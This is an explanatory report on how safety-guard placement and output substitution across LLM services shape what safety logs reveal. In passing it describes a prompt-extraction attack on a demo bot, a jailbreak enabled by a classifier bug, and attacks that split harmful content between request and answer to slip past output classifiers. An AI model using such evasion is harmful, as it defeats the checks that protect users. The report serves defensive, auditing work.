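# How filter placement and output substitution shape what safety logs can reveal

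## What guards and safety logs are, and what a reviewer asks of them

A large language model is a program that writes text in answer to a request. Companies that offer these models to the public, or build products on them, usually add software that checks requests and answers for things like malware, help with weapons or encouragement of self-harm. This software can stop an answer or change it. Vendors sell it as filters, guardrails, safety classifiers or rails. This report uses *guard* to mean any component outside the model's own answer that checks a request or an answer and can act on it.

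Services also keep a *safety log* of requests, the guards' findings, the response to those findings, and the answers. Engineers use it to tune the guards, and investigators use it to work out what happened when something goes wrong. But the guards also affect what ends up in the log. If a guard stops a request before the model starts writing, there is no answer to store. If it replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, the log may contain only that message. How much a log can reveal about harm therefore depends on where the guards are placed and what they do with the things they catch.

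### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a locked wireless network. An *input guard* checks the request before the model answers. If the guard lets it through, the model writes a reply, called the *original answer*. An *output guard* checks that reply, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing it. The *delivered answer* is whatever the user, or the program that sent the request, finally receives.

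For most requests, the service delivers the original answer. In *output substitution*, it delivers something else, such as a stock apology, an edited text or an answer from a second model, leaving two answers to log. NVIDIA's guard software, NeMo Guardrails, can store both. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *nemoguardrails.guardrails.telemetry*, after a block, the record of the model call holds the raw response and the record of the whole request holds the refusal message.

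Not every service has all of these stages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that checks only requests and leaves answers to a future release. Microsoft runs both requests and answers through classifiers in Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), who work for a vendor that sells this kind of product, propose a design with four phases, which are admission, generation, intervention and logging. A request that the firewall rejects at admission reaches the logging phase without an answer.

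### Verdict, action and outcome

Suppose the input guard gives the wireless request a score of 0.95 for hacking. That score is the *verdict*; other guards return a category or a plain yes or no. The service blocks everything above 0.9, so it blocks the request. That is the *action*. The *outcome* is what the person ends up with and whether it does any harm. Here they get no instructions. That is good if they wanted to read a neighbour's email, but if they had forgotten the password to their own router, they have lost a useful answer. If the model would have declined anyway, the block made no difference.

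Often one party gives the verdict and another chooses the action. The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* returns a safety verdict and a policy category, and the application decides whether to allow, block, log, route or escalate the request. If a customer lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, they will probably see more blocks the next day, even though the guard and the kind of traffic are the same. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues list several possible actions, which are blocking, redacting part of a text, redirecting to a safe response, and raising an alert without blocking. More broadly, a service can pass a text, block it, replace it, mask part of it, reroute the request to another model, or *annotate*, which means recording the verdict but delivering the answer unchanged.

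Some record formats keep the verdict and the action apart. One of Microsoft's tracing formats stores a guard's findings separately from its decision to allow or deny. Microsoft's usage metrics for Azure OpenAI count "Harmful Volume Detected", which includes content that the filter only annotated, separately from "Blocked Volume". On its monitoring dashboard, however, Microsoft describes the amount of blocked content in each category as "an all-up statistic of harmful requests". This is wrong because the figure includes harmless requests that the filter blocked by mistake and omits harmful ones that it missed. NVIDIA's *Metric Reference* defines a similar counter for blocked requests, whose only label records whether an input or an output guard did the blocking. That counter is sound as a count of actions but misleading if someone reads it as a count of harms.

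Outcomes are harder to log because somebody has to judge them. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced an open guard of the same name, separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. GPT-4 assigned the labels, and people then checked 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 92% of items for request harm and 95% for refusal, but only 82% for response harm. It was therefore least reliable on the judgement that matters most to a safety reviewer, even with the full text available.

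### Refusals that the model writes itself

Developers train models to refuse some requests on their own. Such a refusal is an original answer like any other, and the output guard will normally pass it, since "I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful. A guard that blocks a request may return almost the same sentence. The user cannot tell whether the model or the guard refused, and sometimes the person reading the log cannot either.

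How far the records differ depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a refusal by a safety classifier as a response with a special stop reason, "refusal", and a refusal by the model as ordinary text. But in June, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's site, that both kinds have that stop reason and that a category field shows which classifier acted. An empty category does not rule out a classifier, because Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the field is also empty when a classifier's refusal fits no named policy area. An analyst with a record from that summer marked "refusal" with no category would have to find out which of the two descriptions applied. Classifier refusals also arrive as successful responses, so a team that watches only its error rate will not notice them.

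Customers face the same ambiguity. One user on Microsoft's support forum had switched off the content filters and still received "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." The reply attributed this both to the model's own refusal behaviour and to internal "guardrail" mechanisms, which are different things.

Whoever runs the guard can easily separate its blocks from the model's refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested a guard that replaced the model's response with a fixed string, so no blocked request could also contain a refusal by the model. They counted exact matches of the string as guard blocks and had another model identify refusals among the remaining responses. A looser match would have counted some of the model's own refusals as guard blocks. When harmful requests were sent as text, in the form that a deployed guard would receive, the guard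 blocked 28 to 30 out of every 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44. The guard thus produced 41–45% of the refusals, though a results table would normally attribute all of them to it. Zhang and colleagues add that this is a share of refusals, not of harm prevented. The model might well have refused many of the blocked requests too.

An outsider does not know the guard's fixed string and has to guess which refusals came from a guard. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures and sorted the refusals into error messages, canned texts that were identical for many different figures, and generated refusals. They assumed that errors and canned texts came from guards, and that generated refusals came from the model's training. This seems safe enough for moderation errors but less safe for canned texts, because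 training can also leave a model with a stock sentence that it repeats word for word.

Even when researchers know that a guard did the blocking, they do not agree on how to enter it:

- *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) codes a block by Azure's filter as a refusal, with an extra flag for the filter.
- *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark on harmful jokes, puts blocked and empty responses in its "harmful" class, on the grounds that dropping them would flatter the models. They made up under 1% of its samples, so little hung on the choice.
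- UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has an evaluation tool called Inspect that records Anthropic's classifier refusals as "content_filter".

Azure's error message adds to the confusion because it begins "The response was filtered" even when the filter rejected the request and the model wrote no response.

### What a reviewer wants to know

A reviewer may read a log after an incident, or because someone wants to know whether the guards are worth keeping. Either way, the reviewer has three questions to ask of it.

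The first is what happened in this case: what the user sent, what each guard concluded, what the service did, and what the user received. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the system used for this purpose. They note that public incident databases rarely contain such material because reporting is voluntary and the material is sensitive.

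The second question is how often it happens, and here totals matter more than any single record. NVIDIA's *Metrics for Guardrails* makes a similar distinction between tracing, which covers what happens on a particular request, and metrics, which cover how the system has behaved over the last few minutes. It describes running metrics alone as common in production because they add less overhead. If a service does this and keeps no other records, a reviewer can find out how many blocks occurred but can't examine any of them individually.

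The third question is what the model would have written, or the user would have received, if the guard had not acted. This is the *counterfactual answer*. The log may contain most of what the reviewer needs if an output guard stepped in and the service kept the original answer. But when an input guard stops a request, the model never writes an answer, so the log can't contain one.

The third question can also come up implicitly. Ezell and colleagues take aviation, healthcare and industry as models for incident reporting, and those fields record near-misses as well as accidents. A blocked harmful request is a near-miss only if the model would have complied with it had it not been blocked.

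### An invented service

In this invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. An input guard flags 1,200 requests, 800 harmful and 400 benign, and the service blocks them all. The guard misses the other 200 harmful requests. The model has had some safety training and would refuse many harmful requests without the guard. For simplicity, any answer to a harmful request counts as harmful.

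| Requests | Number | What the service does | Left alone, the model would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 800 | Blocks them | 200 |
| Benign, flagged | 400 | Blocks them | 400 |
| Harmful, missed | 200 | Passes them to the model | 80 |

The remaining 98,600 requests are benign, and the guard lets them through.

The service's log records 1,200 blocks. Of these, 200, or one in six, prevented harmful answers that the model would have given without the guard. Another 600 replaced refusals that the model would have written anyway in response to harmful requests, and the remaining 400 withheld harmless answers from users. Users also received 80 harmful answers to requests that the guard missed.

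The guard still reduced the number of harmful answers users received from 280 to 80, a cut of about 71%. A reviewer who knew those two figures could fairly call the guard a success, but might still ask whether the reduction justified losing 400 answers. The figure of 1,200 does not help the reviewer make either judgement.

The invented guard is fairly lenient, since its 400 benign blocks are only about 0.4% of benign requests. The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* wrongly flagged 4.3% across seven benchmarks, which would mean more than 4,200 false alarms on this traffic, though benchmarks include many more borderline cases than everyday use does. *EnigmaForge* (2026) put 600 reasoning problems to Claude Fable 5.1, and the provider's filter blocked 585 of them. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. Those 14 are hardly a random sample, but the 585 blocks are plainly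 not evidence of 585 attempts at harm.

The number 200 came from the last column of the table, which the invented service's log doesn't have. The same guard would have prevented 800 harmful answers with a more compliant model that would have answered all 800 flagged harmful requests, and none with a stricter model that would have refused them all. The log would show "1,200 blocked" in both cases.

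## Where the guard sits: before, during or after the model's answer

The invented service could have counted the 200 answers it prevented if its guard had checked answers instead of requests. The model would have replied to all 1,200 flagged requests, and the log could have kept the replies. In general, the later a guard acts, the more text there is to log, and the more of the answer the user may already have read.

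The table shows what exists when a guard blocks something. The last column assumes the service stores everything it can, which is optimistic. The tracing feature in NVIDIA's guard software, for instance, records prompts and responses only if someone turns that option on.

| When the guard checks | What the model has written | What the user has seen | The most a log can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model answers | Nothing | Nothing | The request and the verdict |
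| In parallel with the model, on the request alone | Part or all of an answer | Nothing | The request, the verdict and whatever the model wrote before the block |
| On the finished answer | The whole answer | Nothing | The request, the verdict and the whole answer |
| On a streamed answer, before each piece goes out | The answer up to the block | The pieces that passed | The answer up to the block |
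| On a streamed answer, after each piece goes out | The answer up to the block | Nearly all of that | The answer up to the block |
| After delivery | The whole answer | The whole answer | The request, the verdict and the whole answer |

### Before the model answers

An NVIDIA tutorial shows how little an input guard leaves to log. Its example is the "ABC Bot", which answers employees' questions about a made-up company. A user tells the bot to ignore its instructions and print a copy of them, and the unguarded bot does so. The tutorial then adds an input guard that prompts a language model to check whether the message breaks company policy. The model outputs "Yes", and the user gets "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

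The check was the only model call, and it took 0.42 seconds and 181 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its record contains the user's message, the policy and the word "Yes", but no answer from the bot. Readers of the tutorial know what the bot might have written only because NVIDIA had sent the same message before adding the guard. That earlier result is weak evidence, since NVIDIA warns that the trick doesn't work every time.

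An input guard can also edit a request, for example by masking personal details, before passing it to the model. There are then two versions to log, the one the user typed and the one the model received. A reviewer who has only the user's version may find the model's answer hard to explain.

### In parallel with the model

A guard that runs before the model delays every answer. When a user asked the ABC Bot "How many vacation days do I get?", the guard took 0.68 seconds and found no problem, and the answer took another 0.58 seconds, so the check accounted for more than half the wait. NeMo Guardrails can instead start generating the answer while the check is still running. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, this can hide the delay because most prompts are safe, and the library discards the response if the guard blocks the prompt.

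The user can't tell a guard that runs alongside the model from one that runs first, but the log could record the difference, because the model has written some text by the time the verdict arrives. How much text depends on whether the guard or the model finishes first. After half a second the model may have written only a sentence or two, though that is often enough to tell a refusal from the start of a helpful answer. If the service throws this text away, it has still used much of the compute that an output guard requires, but its log holds only the evidence an input guard would leave.

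Outsiders can't always tell which arrangement a provider uses. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* said that Azure customers would pay for both prompt and completion tokens when the filter rejected a prompt, "due to the asynchronous nature of the content filtering system". Read literally, this means the model had already begun to answer. The 2026 version of the billing note, in Microsoft's *Content streaming*, says that customers pay only for the evaluation of a rejected prompt. Microsoft may have changed the design or only the wording.

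### On the finished answer

In the next part of the tutorial, NVIDIA adds an output guard. A user reports a misprint in the company slogan, "ixiot", and suggests that the x should be a d. The input guard allows the message. The bot replies that the correct slogan is "idiot", and the output guard blocks the reply. The exchange now takes three model calls in sequence, to check the request, write the answer and check the answer. Together the calls took 1.89 seconds and used 504 tokens. A request that passes both guards takes the same three calls.

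The user sees the same refusal as before, but the record contains much more. The bot's answer appears as the output of the second call and again in the third call, because the guard's prompt has to include the answer being checked. A service that stored only its guards' calls would therefore still have the withheld text.

However, the call record can be misleading. The tutorial later adds a list of banned words, and the bot writes a sentence containing one of them, "proprietary". The user instead gets "I cannot talk about proprietary technology." The summary again lists three model calls, and the last is an output check that returned "No", meaning the sentence didn't need to be blocked. The guard that blocked the sentence is missing from the summary because looking up a word in a list doesn't take a model call. Someone who had only those calls would see that both checks had passed the exchange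 and would wrongly conclude that the user received the bot's sentence.

### How Azure OpenAI reports a block

Azure OpenAI reports blocked prompts and blocked answers in different ways. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* sets out what the calling program receives:

| What happens | HTTP status | Sign in the response | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter rejects the prompt | 400 (bad request) | Error code "content_filter" | None |
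| The filter rejects a finished answer | 200 (success) | finish_reason "content_filter" | Normally none |
| The filter stops a streamed answer | 200 | finish_reason "content_filter" in the last piece | Whatever went out before the stop |
| The filter fails to run | 200 | An error inside "content_filter_results" | The whole answer, unchecked |

A team that searches its logs for failed calls will find the blocked prompts and miss the blocked answers. Another Microsoft page, on default safety policies, could cause this mistake because it describes "an error response" in both cases. The more detailed page is the better guide because it shows an example of each response.

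The number of blocks also depends on whether one counts answers or requests. A program can ask Azure for several answers to one prompt, and the filter checks each answer separately. One successful call can therefore contain both an answer that passed and one that didn't, so 500 blocked answers may come from far fewer than 500 requests.

As the last row of the table shows, Azure delivers the answer even if the filter is down or too slow, with an ordinary finish_reason such as "length" and a separate message, "The contents are not filtered". A log that keeps only the finish_reason therefore doesn't show whether the filter passed the answer or never checked it. NeMo Guardrails has no single rule for such failures. NVIDIA leaves the behaviour to each integration and advises customers to test it.

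An Azure customer may get little evidence from a filter that checks finished answers, even though this placement is supposed to provide the most. When the filter rejects an answer, the customer normally receives no text. Microsoft says that it doesn't store prompts or completions for content filtering, so the withheld answer may not survive anywhere unless another Microsoft system has kept a copy. Azure still charges for the completion tokens that the model generated before the filter acted, so the customer can find out from the bill that the model wrote something.

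### As the answer streams

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. The guard then has to classify unfinished text, and the service's developers have to decide whether to hold back each piece until the guard has checked it.

By default, Azure collects streamed text in chunks and checks each one before either releasing it or ending the stream with an error. A user may therefore read the first half of an answer before the second half trips the filter, but won't receive the chunk that tripped it. The other option, Asynchronous Filter, sends text immediately and checks it afterward. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, roughly a long paragraph.

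In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" and they start to stream. The service then reports protected text somewhere between characters 65 and 1,056, counting from the start of the prompt, and stops. These reports cover only text already sent, so the user had received up to 991 characters of the answer by then.

In a second example from Microsoft, the answer is harmless, and the service sends the usual "stop" message when the model finishes. It sends the last verdict, which covers most of the answer, after that message, so a logger that stops recording at "stop" would miss it.

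Microsoft (2023) first offered the asynchronous mode only to "approved, trusted customers", and customers still needed approval in October 2024. Any customer can now turn it on. So a reviewer can't tell from a "content_filter" log entry alone whether the user saw the offending text, and also has to find out which mode the customer was using that day. NeMo Guardrails offers the same choice through a setting called "stream_first".

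Either way, the log has only the beginning of the answer. As of September 2025, Anthropic returned the partial text when a classifier stopped a stream, and charged for output up to that point. It also told developers to remove or rewrite the refused turn before continuing the conversation, because otherwise the refusals would continue. This advice helps keep a chatbot usable, but a developer who follows it in the only stored copy of the conversation will delete the text that a reviewer needs.

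### Guards that read the request and the answer together

Anthropic's published designs show why it can matter what a guard reads as well as when it reads it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one guard for requests and another for answers. The output guard never sees the request. It scores the answer after every token, and the service stops the stream when a score passes a threshold.

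The developers trained this guard to predict, from the opening of an answer, whether the whole answer would be harmful. A high score in a log is therefore partly a prediction about text the model had not yet generated. If the stream stops after two harmless sentences, the log can't show whether the rest of the answer would have been harmful.

A verdict also doesn't show when delivery stopped. During Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question. The cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output guard had flagged the answer. A log of verdicts alone would have made the guard appear to work, because it would have recorded the flag but not the tokens delivered afterward.

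The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes attacks that exploit the separation of the two guards. In one example, a user poses a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The model's answer reads like a fairy tale on its own, but combined with the clues in the request it is a recipe for hydrochloric acid. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions real attempts in which attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

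The newer design uses a single "exchange classifier". It first checks the request alone, so it can still block before the model has written anything. It then checks the answer in batches as the model writes, each time alongside the request. This one guard occupies two positions in the table, so a log entry that gives only its name doesn't show whether there was an answer to keep. A human reviewer needs the same context as the classifier. If a company stores answers separately from requests, perhaps for privacy, the reviewer will see only text that appears to be about food flavourings, without the request needed to interpret it.

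Anthropic's version for live traffic adds a first stage that uses less compute, a linear probe that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For the rest, the probe's score is the only one to log, and recomputing it from a saved transcript requires running the text through the same model again.

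The probe's scores also mean something different from those of the 2025 output guard. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe so that a harmless opening can get a low score even when the answer later turns harmful. Its score is closer to a judgement of the text so far than to a forecast of the rest. A reviewer comparing logs from before and after a switch from the guard to the probe would need to know about this difference.

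When Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. They note that this may underestimate the attacks' success, presumably because a user could already have read something useful before the flag. Any log that records a streamed answer simply as "blocked" may understate an attack's success in the same way.

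### Tool calls and retrieved documents

An agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to send email or search a database. Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, Foundry, offers checks on an agent at four points: the user's input, each tool call, each tool response, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview.

Suppose an agent decides to email a customer list to an outside address. Microsoft applies its tool-call controls before the agent invokes the tool, so a guard can stop the email from going out. The log can then contain the tool's name, the address and the list, which show what the agent intended to do even though the email was never sent.

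A blocked email is better evidence than a blocked request because it shows what the agent tried to do, not just what someone asked for. It still doesn't prove that the guard prevented harm. The address might have been mistyped and the email might have bounced, or the mail server might have refused to send the attachment. The log also can't show what the agent would have done next without the block, because the block changed the agent's situation.

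A guard on tool responses acts after the tool has run. If an agent deletes a file and the guard blocks the tool's confirmation, the file is gone but the agent hasn't received it. The log may use the same word, "blocked", for this and for an email that a guard stopped before it was sent.

Guards on retrieved documents leave even less of a trace in the conversation. Many chatbots look up passages in a company's files and add them to the prompt. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* can reject a passage before it reaches the model, or mask part of it. The model then answers without the removed text, and the reply looks ordinary to the user. If a rejected passage contained instructions planted by an attacker, a log of the final prompt and answer won't show the attempt, so the service has to store the passage separately.

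With so many checkpoints, a missing verdict is easy to misread. In Foundry, an agent's guard settings completely override those of the underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of a model with a check for violence and an agent that has one for input and output but not for tools. The tool calls are then not checked for violence, so the absence of flags there doesn't show that they were free of it. Azure's check for attacks hidden in documents has a similar gap, because it depends on the developer marking which parts of the prompt are documents.

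### After delivery, and answers that disappear

Some checks happen only after the user has the answer. Separately from its content filter, Microsoft monitors Azure OpenAI for abuse and emails the customer once it has confirmed that abusive behaviour has passed a threshold. By then the user has probably read the answers, so it is too late to prevent harm from them, though Microsoft can suspend the customer's access to prevent more. The log can be complete if it has been kept. If a customer deletes its records after a week, a warning in the second week will be of little use.

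A harder case is an app that shows an answer and then removes it. On February 16, 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. When Roose asked what its darkest wishes might be, the chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, and then a stock message replaced the list. Roose thought a safety filter had caused the replacement. The published transcript has only a bracketed description in place of the list.

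Similarly, Microsoft now advises customers who use the asynchronous filter that their apps should remove text already on the screen when a late signal arrives.

Such an answer doesn't fit neatly into the table because the user received the original for a few seconds and then a substitute. If the app saves only the final version of the conversation, its record will have the stock message as the delivered answer. A screenshot taken before the substitution will have the original answer, and both records will be authentic. A reviewer who trusts the saved conversation might well accuse the user of faking the screenshot.

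Settling the matter would require a log of the original text and the times when it was sent, flagged and removed. Azure's signal can establish that the filter stopped the stream, but the customer has to log the removal because it happens in the customer's app. Unlike the saved conversation alone, a full set of times can show that the screenshot is plausible, but it can't prove that the user read the answer before it disappeared.

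### The case for input guards, and the price in evidence

Although later guards leave better evidence, some developers block requests at the start, usually because doing so is fast, takes little compute, and prevents the model from producing the harmful text.

Blocking requests before the model answers saves little compute overall when most requests aren't blocked. The ABC Bot needed one call for the request it blocked at the start and three for the one it blocked at the end. But the invented service would make 198,800 model calls with only an input guard (100,000 checks and 98,800 answers) and 200,000 with only an output guard, a difference of 0.6%. Answers usually take more compute than checks, but if the two guards take the same amount, the saving can't exceed 1.2%, the share of requests the guard blocks. The saving would be much larger during an automated attack, when the guard might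 block most of the traffic.

The bigger expense is having a capable guard check every answer. Anthropic's first exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair of guards it replaced. Anthropic estimates that the later version, with the probe, adds about 1% to the cost of running one of its larger models. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to checking answers than it was, at least for companies that can read their own model's activations.

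Speed is also a mixed argument for an input guard. The blocked user got a reply in 0.42 seconds instead of 1.89, but that user's convenience matters least, unless the guard was mistaken. Everyone else waits for the check. Running the check in parallel with the model removes most of the wait, but the model then starts answering requests that the guard will block. An input guard does have a clear advantage over a guard that needs the finished answer, because waiting for the finished answer rules out streaming.

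The third and strongest reason is that nobody can leak or steal an answer the model never wrote. If the invented service switched to an output guard and kept everything, its log would gain 200 harmful answers, and a company might reasonably not want to store weapons instructions. Masking doesn't solve this by itself. NVIDIA warns that its guards for personal data don't automatically clean application logs, so a phone number hidden from the user may still be in the log. Input guards also help protect output guards. Sharma and colleagues trained their input guard to block requests that try to set up a code, because an output guard might not understand the coded answer.

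When an input guard blocks a request, the model writes no answer, so any figure for prevented harm has to be an estimate. A service could limit this to some topics by blocking requests about weapons at the input, while for less dangerous topics it records the input guard's verdict and leaves the decision to an output guard. Even if the invented service left the decision to the output guard for all its flagged requests, the model would write only 1,200 more answers, and 400 of those would go to people whose requests were harmless.

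## What the guard does to a flagged answer: block, replace, mask or annotate

Once the model has written an answer and a guard has flagged it, the action decides how much of the text gets any further. Suppose an employee asks an office chatbot who handled expense claim 212, and the model writes: "Priya Nair filed claim 212 and Tom Beck approved it. Questions to tom@example.com." An output guard flags the answer because it contains personal data. The service then has three main options:

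| Action | Delivered answer | Originals that would lead to the same delivered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Block and send a fixed message | "Sorry, I can't share that." | Every answer that the guard blocks |
| Mask | "{NAME} filed claim 212 and {NAME} approved it. Questions to {EMAIL}." | The same text with any names and any address |
| Annotate | The original, with the label "personal data" in the log | Only this one |

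When the guard replaces flagged answers with a fixed message, nobody can work out the original answer from the message, because every blocked answer gets the same one. An empty response, which Azure normally returns, has the same effect. Annotation leaves the original answer unchanged, so no information is lost.

Masking keeps the structure of a sentence but removes the values. Suppose a masked answer reads "{NAME} approved the claim filed by {NAME}". In an office of ten people, the two tags could stand for any of 100 pairs of names, and in ten of those pairs somebody approved their own claim. An auditor would want to rule that out but can't do so from the masked text. Numbered tags such as {NAME_1} and {NAME_2} would show that the two people were different without revealing either name.

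All this concerns the delivered text. If the service also stores the original answer, a reviewer can still read it in full, even when the user received only a fixed message. The next question is what real products store.

### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud service that offers models from several companies. Customers can attach a guard called Bedrock Guardrails, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions for it. Block replaces the text with a message the customer chose. Mask replaces personal details with tags and works only with the sensitive information filter. Detect, Amazon's name for annotation, delivers the text unchanged and reports what the guard found. AWS recommends it mainly for testing a guard before turning on blocking.

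The customer chooses one action for requests (inputAction) and another for answers (outputAction). For example, a bank could let people type their card numbers but mask any card number in a reply. The customer also writes two fixed messages, one for blocked requests and one for blocked answers. If the customer ticks a checkbox to use the same message for both, the message doesn't show whether the model wrote anything.

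AWS's example of detect mode shows both the verdict and the action. The guard has detected violence ("detected": true) with LOW confidence, the filter's strength is HIGH, and the action is NONE. At that strength the filter would normally block even a low-confidence finding, so a reviewer who sees a block for violence should check the confidence before concluding that the text was violent.

These details are part of the *trace*, a report that Bedrock can send back with the answer. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* defines four fields for it:

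- **inputAssessment**: what the guard found in the request.
- **outputAssessments**: what it found in the answer or answers.
- **modelOutput**: the text that the model wrote.
- **actionReason**: why the guard acted.

The modelOutput field is the most valuable one for a reviewer because, according to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, it contains the output that the guard blocked. It can't help after an input block, because Bedrock then discards the model's run and returns the fixed message, as AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains.

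All four fields are optional, and Bedrock returns the trace only if the calling program requests it. Without the trace, a program using Bedrock's InvokeModel call gets one field, set to INTERVENED or NONE. By AWS's definition, a guard in detect mode would report NONE both when it found violence and when it found nothing. InvokeModel also uses different names for the assessments, "input" and "outputs", so an analyst who searches a log for "inputAssessment" will miss those calls.

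### What survives in Amazon's stored logs

The trace goes to the calling program, which may throw it away. AWS offers several ways to keep some or all of the information:

| Record | What starts it | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own log | The customer writes code to save each response | The delivered answer and, if requested, the trace |
| Model invocation log | The customer switches it on | Requests and responses in full |
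| CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity | The customer selects guardrail events | An entry for each guardrail evaluation |
| The metric InvocationsIntervened | Nothing, since it comes with the service | A count of interventions |

AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* explains the first and last rows, and AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains the third. The model invocation log matters most here. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, it is off by default and misses calls made through some Bedrock endpoints, including bedrock-mantle. A customer can therefore have a complete log for one application and none for another.

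The published format of the Bedrock invocation log has no field for a guard's findings, but the stored response can evidently include them. The security company Elastic publishes a rule, *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, that searches these logs for the action BLOCKED and the confidence HIGH. The rule can only find matches if those values reach the log.

The original text survives a block as well. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that everything the guardrail blocks will appear as plain text in the invocation logs if the customer has enabled them. Garcia (2025), in *Securing Your Amazon Bedrock Environments With Prowler*, gives an example with masking. A user typed a card number into a chat, the model later repeated it, and the guard replaced it with {CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER}. In the logged record, modelOutput still contained the model's sentence with the full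 number, and so did a field called "match", which held the number itself. Garcia, who writes for a security vendor, treats this as a leak and recommends encrypting the logs and restricting access to them, but the same record lets a reviewer recover the text that the guard masked.

Garcia's record includes a trace. AWS's warning does not exclude calls without one, but modelOutput is part of the trace. A customer who relies on the original outputs should therefore turn the trace on, or at least send a test request and check what gets logged.

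According to AWS, blocking does not keep sensitive data out of the log. A customer who wants the data out has to disable the log or use a separate tool that masks the log itself. Some vendors get this wrong. The monitoring company Datadog, for example, has a rule that requires customers to choose BLOCK over MASK "to prevent sensitive data from being logged".

When the guard masks a request, the log can also mislead. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* explains that the log's input field always contains the original request, even though the model received the masked one. A reviewer who finds personally identifiable information (PII) there, such as a phone number, might reasonably assume that the model received it too, especially since AWS describes the field as the "request body sent to the model".

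The filter for personal data also skips text that the model passes to tools. If an agent mentions a customer's email address in its reply and writes it to a file, the user sees {EMAIL} while the file contains the real address. The trace will have a finding for the reply but not for the file.

### Azure's "detected" and "filtered"

Azure OpenAI has a simpler way to record the verdict separately from the action. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes how customers can set some checks, such as those for copied code or for attacks in the prompt, to either "annotate" or "filter". The record has two fields, "detected" and "filtered". When an answer is flagged, "detected" is true in both modes, but "filtered" is true only in filter mode. Both fields are false for a clean answer.

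In one of Microsoft's examples, the check finds code from a public GitHub repository in an answer. The user still receives the answer, and the record includes the repository's address and licence. Microsoft strongly recommends that the application show the citation to the user, who may have to comply with the licence. Blocking the answer would have served the user less well, and the customer would probably have learned less.

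For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, Azure records a severity (safe, low, medium or high) instead of "detected", which makes it easier to compare one month with another. In Microsoft's example, the service blocks medium and high severity and lets low severity through. If the number of filtered answers later rises, an analyst can use the severities to tell whether the customer tightened the policy or the traffic got worse.

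Filtering may also make the verdict less detailed. Microsoft has a check for "ungrounded" claims, which the source documents don't support. Its example for annotate mode gives the position of the unsupported passage, from character 27 to 127. The example for filter mode has only the two fields.

Bedrock can return the withheld answer to the customer in modelOutput, while Azure normally returns no text after a block. An Azure customer who wants the text can set a check to annotate and block flagged answers in its own application. The application then receives the answer with the verdict, saves both, and shows the user a fixed message in place of a flagged answer, but a bug in the customer's code could let a flagged answer through.

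### Answers that the service has rewritten

A service can have a flagged answer rewritten and check it again instead of withholding it. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models, one of whose intended uses is answering citizens' questions about public services. A module placed after the model uses hand-written rules and trained classifiers to look for factual, ethical and safety problems. It can prompt the model again for a corrected answer and can also remove personal details.

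Rewriting is harder to undo than masking because no tags mark what has changed. If a citizen receives wrong advice about a benefit, the error may have been in the model's first draft, or the correction may have introduced it. A reviewer can tell which only if the service kept each draft with the verdict on it. If the log has only the final text, a model that needed three attempts looks the same as one that got it right the first time.

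Limiting the number of attempts makes this easier. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) tested a design that allows one rewrite and one further check, then blocks the answer if the guard still flags it. With this design, a log has to hold at most two drafts and two verdicts for each request.

The paper compared rewriting flagged answers with blocking them. On its internal test set, rewriting produced useful answers in 117 cases where blocking did not, and the reverse never happened. Harmful content reached the user in the same 30 cases under both designs. Since blocking stops every answer the guard flags, the guard must have missed these. The guard's position made a bigger difference than rewriting did. A guard on answers gave useful results in 498 cases where a guard on requests didn't, and the reverse was true in 25.

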